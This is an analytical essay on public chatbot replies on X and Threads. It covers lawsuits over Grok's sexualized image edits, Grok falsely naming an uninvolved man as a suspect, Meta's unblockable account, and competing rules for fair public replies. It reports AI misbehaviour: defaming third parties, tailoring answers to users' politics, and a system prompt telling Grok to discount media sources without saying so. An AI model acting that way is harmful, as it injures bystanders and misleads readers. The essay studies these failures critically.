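The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and Grok's owner under consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026, an approach that largely avoids the dispute over who created the images. Both states allege that the companies' own assurances about Grok's safeguards misled people. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Penalties can reach $2,500 for each willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

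The Virginia complaint calls the weak safeguards a deliberate strategy to win users for a lagging product, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). X's safety team replied the same day that its rules prohibit such images. It said users had deliberately got around the safeguards and the company had since tightened them. Neither court has ruled on these claims.

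### Investigations, lawsuits and bans

Several governments acted within weeks. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access after the company promised changes. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland followed in February. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act is still open.

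The main court cases are at very different stages:

| Case | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Offlimits against Grok's owner and X, Amsterdam | Interim order on 26 March 2026 |
| Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, against Grok's owner, London | Filed in June 2026 |
| Grok's owner against a user, Texas | Filed in July 2026 |
| Proposed class action by women against Grok's owner, California | Judge refused in September 2026 to pause it or move it to Texas |
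| Al-Khatahtbeh against Grok's owner and X, California | Filed on 18 November 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon against SpaceX, X and Grok's owner | Filed on 23 November 2026 |

The women in the California class action can sue without revealing their names. The company wanted them identified, but the judge found their fears of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. If a woman sues over a sexual image under her own name, more people may look for it.

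New laws increasingly target the tool, so that victims do not have to identify each person who prompts it. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate nonconsensual sexualized images, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. Grok's owner challenged the law. A federal judge refused on 4 September to block it, even though the US Justice Department had sided with the company, Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports.

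The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is easiest to apply to an app that does nothing else. Grok mostly answers questions, and its terms prohibit undressing people, so its owner may well argue that the ban is not meant for tools like it. Whether the ban covers Grok could depend on how well its safeguards work in practice.

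Bans also have to define which images they cover. Many of Grok's edits showed women in bikinis or underwear, and a law written for nude pictures may not apply to these edits. In the spring of 2026, Canadian legislators amended a bill to include "nearly nude" images, but rejected a proposal to add humiliating ones, such as pictures of a person covered in bruises.

### False statements and publication to others

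Defamation law fits false accusations better than fake bikini pictures or violent fantasies, which readers usually know are invented. On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Before the authorities had identified a suspect, users on X spread the name of a retired man in Toronto, and Grok repeated it in public replies. The man had nothing to do with the killing, and prosecutors later charged a 22-year-old from Utah.

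The summoner is much less responsible here than in the image cases. Someone who asks "@grok who did this?" has accused nobody and may sincerely want to know. The users who started the rumor are to blame for it, but Grok made it appear neutral.

Defamation law protects a person's reputation, which depends on what other people believe. In English and American law, a false statement is therefore defamatory only if it reaches at least one person other than the person it is about. Lawyers call this publication.

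Suppose Councillor Dahl asks Grok about herself in a private chat, and it answers that she took a bribe. She can't sue for defamation, because nobody else has read it. If someone else gets the same answer in a private chat, one other person has read it, so defamation law can apply to private chats too. But Dahl would probably never find out, and one reader's changed opinion does little measurable damage. If Grok posts the answer in a public thread, her neighbors, colleagues and voters can all read it, and she can save a copy as evidence.

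Dahl would still face obstacles in the United States, where an elected official has to prove that whoever published the statement knew it was false or had serious doubts about it. It is unclear whose knowledge counts when a program writes a sentence that no employee reads before it appears. Her position would improve if she complained and the company left the reply up, because the company would then know it was false.

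A German court has ruled on a false statement in one of Grok's public replies. On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a user in German with a list of organizations that supposedly depend heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a political campaign group, and Grok claimed that a high share of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. It learned of the claim because the exchange was public on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

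On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court prohibited Grok's owner from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for violations (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court held that AI authorship made no difference. It reasoned that readers would take the reply as a statement of fact, especially since Grok describes its own answers as fact-based, and that the company had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on its account.

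This reasoning makes it hard to argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. X's help page warns about errors, but readers of the thread see Grok's own assurances of accuracy instead.

The order is a weaker precedent than it may sound. It was a preliminary injunction, which the court issued without a hearing because the reply was still online. The company had a chance to defend the claim but submitted nothing, so the judges never had to weigh evidence that it was true. As heise's *LG Hamburg* points out, only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent. Campact also asked the court to stop the statement rather than award damages, and German law does not require proof of fault for such an injunction.

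A Munich regional court later made a similar ruling, on 28 May 2026, holding Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists this ruling, too, as an interim injunction. The court treated the summaries as Google's own new statements rather than a display of other people's pages, and rejected the argument that users know to check them. Google planned to appeal. Because the summaries are not posts in a thread, the court's reasoning could also apply to chatbots that answer each user separately.

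Complying with such an order is harder for a chatbot's owner than for a newspaper, which can delete the article. Grok writes a new answer each time someone asks and could repeat the mistake, so its owner has to correct what the model relies on or filter its replies. When heise tested it after the Hamburg order, Grok answered correctly that taxes do not fund Campact and mentioned that false claims about this were circulating. It did not mention that it had made one of them until heise asked.

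A later correction could do little for the man in Toronto because screenshots of the accusation were already circulating. Repeating his name would have spread it further, even in a reply that called the rumor unconfirmed. In those first hours, Grok could have answered accurately without naming anyone by stating that the police had not yet identified a suspect.

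## A chatbot account that Threads users could not block

On 12 May 2026, Meta began testing a chatbot account on Threads that works much like Grok on X. When a user tags @meta.ai in a post or reply, the account answers in public. Meta announced the test in part of one sentence in an update to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a post about the language model behind the chatbot.

At first, only users with public accounts in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore could tag the account. Meta suggested asking it where to stream a movie or how to cook a dish seen on Threads, according to Social Media Today. But users can also tag it under other people's posts, and Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* notes that X users very often do this with Grok to ask whether a post is true. The account replies only in text, so nobody can use it to post altered photos in a thread, as people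 had done with Grok that January.

On the same day, Meta announced a test of private rather than public chatbot answers in group chats on WhatsApp and its other apps. In a "side chat", one member asks Meta AI about the group's discussion, and only that member sees the answer. Because the other members can't see it, a wrong answer won't embarrass anyone in front of the group, but nobody else can correct it.

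### The missing block option

People outside the five countries could not summon the chatbot, but they could see its account, and many went to its first post to complain. Threads lets users block any other account. Some people reported @meta.ai for spam because that process normally ends with an offer to block, but the block did not take effect. The offer never appeared when the reporter for Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot* tried this. Other users got error messages, according to Roya News' *Meta tests new feature on Threads amid user complaints* (2026).

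"Users cannot block Meta AI" became the top trend on Threads, which counted more than a million posts on the topic. MediaPost's *Threads Tests AI Integration, Angers Users* quotes several replies to Meta AI's account, including "We don't want you here" and "Either I get to block you or I uninstall this godforsaken app."

These people objected to the chatbot's presence, not to anything it had written about them. The test was at most a day old, so few of them could have been the target of a public reply yet. The protest is therefore good evidence that many people want AI accounts out of their feeds, but we can learn little from it about how many want to avoid being fact-checked.

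Something similar had happened on Bluesky, another social network, where the account of the platform's AI assistant became the second most blocked, after US Vice President JD Vance's. The assistant had posted only an introduction by then, so the people who blocked it were presumably rejecting the idea of an AI assistant on Bluesky rather than its answers.

Meta responded that users could mute the account, mark its posts as "not interested", or hide its replies under their own posts. Many users answered that none of this amounts to blocking. Engadget asked Meta why it had left out the block option, but published its report without an answer.

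Meta had earlier called the same problem a "bug" on Instagram, where users could not block AI-generated profiles left over from a 2023 test. A spokesperson promised that Meta would remove the profiles to fix it, according to The A.V. Club. But Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI* reports that users still could not block @meta.ai on 27 July 2026. Meta probably chose this, because it had left the problem in place for eleven weeks even though a million posts had pointed it out.

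By then Meta had expanded the private version instead. From 27 July, Threads users everywhere could send a post to Meta AI in a direct message and ask about it. Meta said people had wanted context without sharing their conversations publicly. The public test continued in a limited number of countries while Meta gathered feedback to plan a wider release, according to Europa Press' *El asistente Meta AI se incorpora a los mensajes directos de Threads* (2026).

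According to The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026), the private chat is much less contentious than the public account because nobody has to message a chatbot. In the test countries, the public account also publishes its own posts, which reach people who have never tagged it.

### What each control changes

Suppose Anna had posted her claim about Councillor Dahl on Threads, and Ben had tagged @meta.ai beneath it. The controls would affect different people:

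| Action | Effect for the person who takes it | What other people see |
|---|---|---|
| A reader mutes @meta.ai | Its posts should leave that reader's feed | The reply, unchanged |
| A reader marks one of its posts "not interested" | The feed should show fewer posts like it | The reply, unchanged |
| Anna hides the reply | It no longer counts against her under her post | Anna's post without the reply |
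| Anna blocks @meta.ai (not available) | The chatbot could no longer answer under her posts, if Meta designed the block that way | Anna's post without any reply from the chatbot |

It is unclear how thoroughly muting works. Meta's *User Control* describes it as a way to hide someone's posts while still following them, and Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* recommends it to anyone who doesn't want to see an account's content. However, The Next Web says the controls for @meta.ai make the account less visible but don't remove it.

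Even if muting works perfectly, it helps only people who find the chatbot annoying. It could leave Anna worse off, because her followers would still see the chatbot's verdict under her post but she would not. If the verdict was wrong, she wouldn't know to respond.

Hiding gives Anna much more power than blocking would, because she can read each reply, keep the ones that support her and hide the ones that don't. A block would stop the favorable replies too. Those could be common, because Grok judged about half of the posts it was asked about to be true, though Meta AI's record may differ. Meta has therefore withheld blocking and offered hiding, which is more useful to somebody who wants to escape correction.

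Two things limit this power. Meta makes the chatbot's replies visible on the @meta.ai profile, so a reply that Anna hides may still be visible there. Hiding replies also takes more effort as more people ask the chatbot. The man who posted the fake video of a wrecked airport on X drew 312 replies from Grok, and a private person mocked by hundreds of strangers would face the same task.

None of the controls helps Dahl. She can't hide the reply because it isn't under her post, and muting the account would only stop her from seeing what her voters can still read about her. Blocking wouldn't help if it protected only the blocker's own posts. She would need a way to have the reply corrected or removed.

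Ben asked his question in public, perhaps partly for the benefit of other readers, so he loses something when Anna removes the answer from the thread. Since July he has been able to get an answer privately, but other readers won't see it unless he posts it himself.

### Keeping Grok out of a thread on X

X gives people more control over Grok's account. They can mute or block it, and Roboin describes it as just a normal X account. GrokBlock is a browser extension in Mozilla's add-on store. Its makers say that blocking @grok removes its replies but not other users' posts that mention it, and that muting it leaves "muted" labels in the thread. They are promoting an alternative, so they have a reason to stress these drawbacks.

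Blocking on X has also become weaker. Musk announced in September 2024 that a blocked account would still be able to see the blocker's public posts but not engage with them, as Morris (2024) reported in Fortune. Meta says that a blocked account on Threads and its other platforms can no longer view the blocker's content.

This difference matters a good deal for a chatbot. If Anna blocks @grok, the 2024 rule bars it from engaging with her post. But if Ben tags Grok beneath that post, Grok replies to Ben, and the rule might not cover that reply even though it is about Anna. The block would then hide the reply from Anna but leave it visible to everyone else, as muting does.

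Anna could instead stop Ben from replying. X lets a poster limit replies to people they follow or people they mention, and PEN America's *blocking and muting* recommends these limits as a protection against harassment. They keep Grok out by excluding the people who might summon it, but they also exclude others who might have something useful to add. Limiting replies to verified accounts would not work, because Grok has a gold badge. Ben could still quote Anna's post elsewhere and tag Grok there.

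Making the whole account private is the most complete way to refuse Grok. X says on its help page, as quoted by BGR, that this keeps a user's posts out of Grok's training and out of its answers to other people. It also hides the posts from strangers and stops the user from summoning Grok. A newer setting only lets people stop Grok from altering photos they upload, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*.

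People on X can therefore avoid seeing Grok fairly easily, but to keep it from judging their posts, they have to shut out other people too.

### Should a poster be able to refuse?

Threads users can block another person, even a journalist or a professional fact-checker, without giving a reason. In *Meta’s Unblockable AI Bot Sparks User Revolt on Threads*, da Costa calls the right to block unwanted accounts one of the most fundamental rules of social media. It is hard to see why a company's chatbot should have access to users' conversations when they can block any human critic.

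The chatbot's mistakes strengthen this argument. Anna has to rebut a wrong verdict that she never asked for, and hostile strangers can keep summoning the chatbot until an answer embarrasses her. She would have an obvious reason to block a person who kept replying to her posts at other people's request.

But blocking a chatbot removes more than blocking a person does. If Anna blocks one critic, others can still correct her. A chatbot answers everyone through the same account, so one block would stop it from answering anyone under her posts. People who know their posts are false would have the most reason to block it. If blocking had worked, the man who posted the fake airport video could have stopped Grok's checking as soon as it contradicted him, though this would also have spared readers some wrong answers.

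Ben could still correct Anna himself after a block, but he might then attract personal attacks, which corrections made through Grok avoided in Caramancion's small comparison. Some people in his position would probably keep quiet. Private chats don't fully replace a public reply either, because a reader has to doubt a post before asking about it, while a correction in the thread can also reach people who had no doubts.

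Dahl has the strongest objection to a right to refuse, because Anna's post is about her. If Anna could refuse the chatbot's answer, she could make a claim about Dahl while keeping out a reply that might mention the amendment. The argument that people should control their own conversations is stronger when they post about their own lives than when they accuse someone else.

A platform could let posters turn off chatbot replies in advance and display a notice when they do. Readers who saw no chatbot reply would then know that someone might still have asked for one. Some would suspect Anna of hiding something, which would be unfair if she just dislikes AI. But the reactions on Threads and Bluesky suggest that plenty of people would turn the replies off for that reason, so the notice alone shouldn't count for much against her. Turning off all chatbot replies in advance would be fairer to readers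 than letting her hide unfavorable ones individually, especially if hiding them leaves no trace.

The platform could also stop letting posters refuse the chatbot once a post reached a large audience. A limit of 100,000 views, well above the median for posts that open threads with Grok in them, would leave most such posters free to refuse. The rule would apply to a widely shared fake, but also to a private person's post that had spread because people were ridiculing it, when that person most needed to keep strangers' requests out.

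X already overrides posters' wishes by not letting them remove Community Notes from their own posts. But a note appears only after raters from both sides approve it. Posters have a much better reason to refuse a chatbot's reply, which needs no such approval.

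## Whose expectations a public reply should meet

Muting, hiding and blocking affect who sees a chatbot's reply, but not what the reply contains. In a private chat, the company can leave many choices about content to the user. The argument that a public thread needs something else has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Personalization settles disagreements about how a chatbot should answer, because each user can get a different answer.
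2. A public reply is a single text.
3. The people who read it want different things.
4. Some rule must therefore decide whose wishes count.

### How well the premises hold up

Personalization settles disagreements about style, because a user who likes three sentences and a user who likes a page can both have what they want. It can also accommodate some differences in outlook. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) calls a model steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully reflect a perspective that someone selects, such as a school of philosophy or the values of a particular culture.

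Two people who disagree about a fact will still disagree after a chatbot privately gives each of them an answer they like, and at least one of them may now be more confident of something false. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether chatbots fit their answers to a user's political identity in conversations about abortion. When the conversation moved to gun control, only Grok's answers mirrored the identity the user had shown when discussing abortion. Private chats therefore need a rule for factual questions too. A public thread mostly adds conflict over emphasis, context and tone, where several answers could all be accurate.

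The second premise is true of each reply but not of the whole thread. A popular post can attract dozens of replies from Grok, and they may differ, but everyone can see and compare them. A short reply can also leave some detail to a private chat, but that doesn't help with the opening words, which everyone who sees the reply will read.

Readers' wishes also conflict less often than the argument suggests. About a third of public exchanges with Grok are requests for information, and nobody in the thread is likely to mind if it correctly identifies a song. Even in a quarrel, some changes would help nearly everyone. Sorensen and colleagues use a term from economics and call one model a Pareto improvement on another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If we treat each reader's satisfaction as an objective, adding a link to the council minutes about the library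 is close to a Pareto improvement. But Anna and Dahl disagree about whether the reply should mention Dahl's vote or her amendment first, so neither order is a Pareto improvement on the other. To rank those two replies, the owner would have to combine the readers' satisfaction into one score, and the weights in that score would determine whose wishes prevailed.

However, this conclusion is too narrow. The chatbot needs some rule for choosing among possible replies, but that rule needn't depend on what anyone wants, just as a referee awards a penalty regardless of which team wants it more.

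If an owner never picks a rule, the chatbot's training still supplies one. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of sample answers, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that this method assumes a model should fit the average preference and treats differences between people as noise. The raters' average preference then determines how Grok describes Dahl's vote, even though none of the raters are in the thread.

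### Readers whom nobody addressed

Sociologists and linguists studied mixed audiences long before chatbots existed. In *Footing* (1979), Erving Goffman distinguished the participants in a conversation, whether or not they are being addressed, from bystanders, who may overhear it by accident or eavesdrop on purpose. In the library thread, Grok addresses Ben, Anna is an unaddressed participant, and strangers scrolling past are bystanders. Councillor Dahl has no place in this scheme if she never opens X, because the scheme sorts people by how they hear a conversation, not by what they stand to lose from it.

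The linguist Allan Bell added that speakers adjust their style to whoever is listening. *Language Style as Audience Design* (1984) describes New Zealand newsreaders who worked for two radio stations with different audiences and pronounced words differently on each. In Bell's account, the person addressed influences a speaker's style most, and overhearers influence it less. Bell was describing how people talk, not how they should, so his account doesn't show that a chatbot should write for the summoner. The newsreaders could also adjust to each audience separately, whereas Grok's summoner and onlookers read the same thread.

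Alice Marwick and danah boyd (2011) found that Twitter users struggled with the same difficulty because friends, relatives, employers and strangers could all read the same post. They called this context collapse. Some users they asked avoided subjects that might upset part of their audience. A chatbot could do the same, but it would then be least useful on the questions people most want settled.

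The owner has to choose one rule for millions of replies, including the few that get most of the views, and the system can't predict which replies those will be. This is a reason not to let the summoner's wishes govern, even though hardly anyone else reads a typical reply.

People who summon a chatbot in a public thread often want an audience. Mei and colleagues describe a "performative angle" in requests for Grok's opinion, which reminded them of a guest expert on a news program. Anyone who wants an answer only for themselves can ask in the private chat, so asking in public is some evidence that other readers matter to the person asking.

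### Two questions about one burglary figure

Suppose Lena posts, "Burglaries in our town have nearly doubled since 2020." The police recorded 1,600 burglaries in 2019, 1,000 in 2020 and 1,900 in 2025. That is a rise of 90% since 2020 but only 19% since 2019. Omar tags Grok and asks, "Is this true?" Kate tags it and asks, "Isn't this misleading?"

Five rules would produce these replies:

| Rule | Reply to Omar | Reply to Kate |
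|---|---|---|
| Serve the summoner | "Yes. Burglaries rose from 1,000 in 2020 to 1,900 in 2025, an increase of 90%." | "Yes. There were already 1,600 burglaries in 2019, so the increase from that year is only 19%." |
| Follow the evidence, whoever is displeased | "The claim is accurate. Burglaries rose 90%, from 1,000 in 2020 to 1,900 in 2025. But there were 1,600 in 2019, and the rise from that year is 19%." | The same |
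| Set out the range of reasonable views | "Burglaries rose 90% from 2020 and 19% from 2019. Some would call the post fair because it names its starting year. Others would call it misleading because burglaries were much lower that year than the year before." | The same |
| Write what opposed groups would both accept | "The police recorded 1,600 burglaries in 2019, 1,000 in 2020 and 1,900 in 2025." | The same |
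| Protect third persons first | Any of the above, since the post names nobody | Any of the above |

### Serving the summoner

The chatbot has direct evidence only of what the person who summoned it wants, because that person typed a question. It has to guess what everyone else wants. People also expect chatbots elsewhere to serve the person who asks, and if an owner ignored that expectation, people might soon stop summoning the chatbot.

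But Omar and Kate both get a reply that begins with "Yes", a few lines apart, and a reader who sees only one of them gets only part of the information. The reply to Kate treats Lena's post as misleading without mentioning that her figure was right, so Lena could fairly complain. Omar could complain too, because he asked a sincere question and would probably have wanted to know about 2019. A reply that fits the wording of his question doesn't serve him especially well.

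The rule would also give the most influence to people who like to argue. Bobek and colleagues found that debate accounted for 18.6% of requests from people who had summoned Grok more than once, compared with 10.3% from those who had summoned it only once. According to Mei and colleagues, when people asked Grok to reproach another user for hate speech or other toxic behavior, it typically did so. The target may have deserved it, but under this rule the summoner's opinion would be enough to justify the reproach.

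A reputation for siding with whoever asks could also hurt summoners. In Caramancion's small comparison, nobody attacked the users who made corrections through Grok. Summoners might lose that protection if other users came to see each reply as the summoner's own opinion.

### Following the evidence

If the reply depends only on the evidence, Omar and Kate get the same one. Neither can get a more favorable one by wording the question cleverly, and Lena can check the figures. Readers who dislike the reply at least know that someone on the other side would have received it too. This is a large advantage in a thread, where people quote replies against each other.

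The rule's weakness is that it doesn't determine which evidence belongs in a short reply. The three figures can't show whether 2020 was unusually low or 2019 unusually high, though figures from 2015 to 2018 would help. The town's population may also have grown, and people may have become more likely to report burglaries. Each of these details could change a reader's impression, but a reply that included them all would no longer be short.

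Someone also has to decide which sources count as evidence, and on X that is largely the owner. Two owners could sincerely follow this rule and get different replies from their chatbots if one distrusted newspapers and the other distrusted the police.

Kate could complain that the reply opens by calling the post accurate, since many people will stop reading there. Lena could complain that the reply added a "but" even though she named her starting year. Lena's complaint is weaker because the sentence about 2019 doesn't undermine her claim. Kate's is partly fair, though a reply that opened with 2019 would invite the opposite complaint.

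### Setting out the range of views

Sorensen and colleagues call a reply Overton-pluralistic if it covers every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. They separate two kinds of answer:

- A *correct* answer is one that can be conclusively verified, or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with.
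- A *reasonable* answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or significant parts of the population would agree with it.

In their notation, the window for a question x is the set W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}, where R is the set of reasonable question-answer pairs.

The distinction is useful for Lena's post. According to the police figures, burglaries did rise by 90% from 2020, and a reply that presented this as one opinion among several would create false balance. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the post is misleading, depending on what they think a writer owes readers who don't know the 2019 figure. So the rule helps Kate but is much less help to Omar, who asked about a fact and could fairly complain if he got a survey of opinions.

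At its best, the rule protects people from an owner's opinions. If someone asks whether the town should hire more police, a single verdict under Grok's name would be hard to justify to residents who disagreed with it, and the range of views would be more useful to people on both sides.

The main practical problem with this kind of pluralism is that it requires long answers, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, and public replies are short. To avoid false balance, they also suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, which makes the answer even longer. Training is less of an obstacle. Earlier systems combined several models that represented different communities and used another model to summarize their answers, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for teaching a single small model to set out several views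 directly.

The third kind of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues define, distributional pluralism, would be a bad fit for threads. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses it as:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

This means that, for a question x and a group of people g, the model M gives each answer y about as often as the people in the group (H, for human) would give it. That is useful for simulating a survey, but in a thread it would make the verdict depend on chance. If 60% of the town considered Lena's post fair and 40% considered it misleading, each person who asked Grok would have a 60% chance of getting "fair". Omar and Kate would get opposite verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if they asked the same question. Grok could instead report the percentages in every reply, but it would need a poll that nobody has conducted, and a poll wouldn't show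 who was right.

### Writing what both sides would accept

The reply that lists three figures contains no verdict or adjectives. Lena's supporters and her critics could both accept it, and each side would see its own point made. Community Notes tests for such agreement by having people rate each note, but a chatbot has to predict it.

John Rawls gave the best-known philosophical defense of a similar idea. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens and officials settling basic political questions should offer each other reasons that people of different religions and moral outlooks could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. A judge who follows it doesn't justify a ruling by citing scripture, even in a town where most people are religious. A chatbot that answers everyone through one account is in a somewhat similar position, since it can't assume that its readers share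 a worldview.

Rawls's theory of public reason applies to fundamental matters such as constitutional rights, not to everyday discussion in churches, universities and associations. An argument on X about burglaries is much closer to everyday discussion, so applying public reason to it is an analogy. The strength of that analogy depends mostly on how often people treat Grok as an official referee.

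What people accept can also differ from what they could reasonably accept. Suppose that many of Lena's supporters believe the police are hiding burglaries and reject the official figures. If a reply needed their actual approval, it would have to leave the figures out, and any group stubborn enough could keep a fact out of a reply. Under Rawls's standard, Grok could keep the figures, because ordinary methods of checking facts are among the reasons that people with different outlooks share. But somebody would have to judge which objections are reasonable, and on X that would again be the owner.

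Omar could complain about this reply as well. He asked whether the post was true, and Grok left him to work out that it was. Readers who are bad at percentages would get even less from it. Some users dislike this sort of restraint. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that when Grok 4.20 came out, Musk and other users promoted it by comparing its "non woke" answers on cultural questions with those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The headline quotes praise for a chatbot that "doesn't equivocate".

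### Protecting third persons first

Third parties have the strongest claim to protection, because they took no part in the conversation and can lose the most from it. The man in Toronto whom Grok falsely linked to Charlie Kirk's killing gained nothing from the exchange that harmed him. A user who summons the chatbot and gets a vaguer answer than they wanted loses very little by comparison.

But if protecting third persons were the only rule, Grok would often have no guidance. Lena's post names nobody, so the rule can't help Grok choose between 90% and 19%. The rule matters if another user in the thread names a local teenager as the burglar. Grok should then leave the name out of its reply, but it can still give Omar his figures.

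The strongest objection is that powerful people are third persons too. Suppose the town's police chief took office at the start of 2020, and so would look much better if Grok gave only the rise from 2019. If Grok put the chief's interests first, Lena could fairly complain that it was protecting an official from criticism. The rule is much easier to defend if it covers false or unsupported accusations, private details and sexualized images, but not ordinary embarrassment. A councillor who voted for an unpopular budget is entitled to have the vote described accurately, but not to have it left out.

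### Published rules for Grok, ChatGPT and Claude

Grok's published instructions come closest to the rule of following the evidence. In July 2025, according to the text Willison reproduced, the company told Grok to answer questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics by finding "diverse sources representing all parties". Lena's post would fall under this instruction. But the company also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, with "no need to repeat this to the user". A reader of the thread would therefore not learn that Grok had discounted some of its sources. The line about politically incorrect claims, which *Don't Change My View* also reproduces, applied only to "well substantiated" claims.

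These lines concern sources and opinions, and they don't help Grok weigh Omar's interests against Lena's. xAI does test for some of the ways a summoner can distort an answer. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists tests for sycophancy and for what the company calls epistemic bias.

OpenAI publishes much longer rules for the models behind ChatGPT. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates kinds of questions roughly as the burglary example requires. For factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources. For moral questions, it should generally present the relevant context without taking a stance, but should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. Where there are several perspectives, it should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec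 with teen protections* (2025) announced additional principles for teenage users in December. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still described the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior.

Some of these rules would work badly in a public thread. OpenAI lets users override the default of objectivity, and generally wants its models to fulfill requests to argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion. In private, this is harmless and often useful, because the reader of a one-sided argument is the person who requested it. But if Kate asked in a thread for an argument that Lena's post was deceptive, a chatbot following the same rule would post a one-sided attack on Lena under its own name, and other readers might mistake it for the chatbot's own judgment.

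In the document, OpenAI tells the model to treat the user as the recipient unless a higher-authority instruction specifies otherwise, so a company running a public account could define the recipient as everyone in the thread. OpenAI also tells the model to consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets instructions. One error OpenAI wants to prevent is sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person that "may get amplified through social media".

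In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The recommended answer is that some people believe in it and some don't, because the user may be a parent with a child listening. This answer is kind, but it accommodates a mixed audience by avoiding a question that has a correct answer. A chatbot that avoided saying whether Lena's figures were correct would not work as a fact-checker.

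Anthropic published its rules for Claude in January 2026, in a document it calls a constitution. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The constitution distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from everyone else, but asks Claude to consider the interests of both. That would cover Lena and Dahl, though it leaves open how much their interests should count against those of the person asking.

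Published rules are also an imperfect guide to behavior. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that in February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question about abortion and to the first message pressing it for a position. In July, Grok 4.3 took a position on the first question for 34% of strongly liberal users. The study shows that behavior changed between releases, but not why. Nobody can rerun the February test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

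### Using some rules as limits on others

The five rules compete only if each has to determine the whole reply. Most of the objections to them are weaker if each governs the part of the reply that it suits:

- Protection of third persons limits what the reply may contain. Grok leaves out accusations that it can't support, whoever asks for them.
- The evidence determines the factual statements, including any fact without which many readers would draw a wrong conclusion.
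- A range of views replaces the verdict where the question is about values or the evidence is inconclusive.
- Acceptability to both sides guides the choice of words and their order, but can't remove a relevant fact.
- The summoner chooses the subject, the language and, within limits, the amount of detail.

This order is a judgment, and an owner could defend a different one. Its main advantage is that it gives the firmest protection to the people with the least control over the conversation, while letting the summoner control matters that affect other readers little. Serving the summoner works badly as the top priority, but it works well as the last one because the others have already ruled out false or unfair replies.

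The summoner's question can still affect how a reply begins. Omar might get, "Yes, burglaries rose 90% from 2020 to 2025, from 1,000 to 1,900. There were 1,600 in 2019, so the rise from that year is 19%." Kate might get, "The figure is right, but the starting year makes a big difference. Burglaries rose 90% from 2020 and 19% from 2019." Each reply answers its summoner's question, and both contain the same facts. An owner can test the replies by swapping them. If Omar's reply would seem unfair or incomplete under Kate's question, it probably favors Omar too much. The replies that served each summoner separately fail this test because each leaves out the fact that the other depends on.

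Kate could still complain that Grok didn't call the post misleading. Whether it should have depends on what else Lena wrote. If she had blamed the rise on a mayor who took office in 2021, leaving out the return to roughly the 2019 level would be a serious omission, and the reply should point that out. If she only wanted her neighbors to lock their doors, the starting year would hardly matter. The system has to read the whole post to tell these cases apart, and it can't explain the difference in a one-word verdict.

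It is also unclear who should choose the order of the rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed some rules where they didn't. The owner of a public account could do the same, but surveying only the chatbot's users would miss many of the people affected. The survey would also need to include people like Lena, whose posts others have questioned, and people like Dahl, who may never have used the chatbot.
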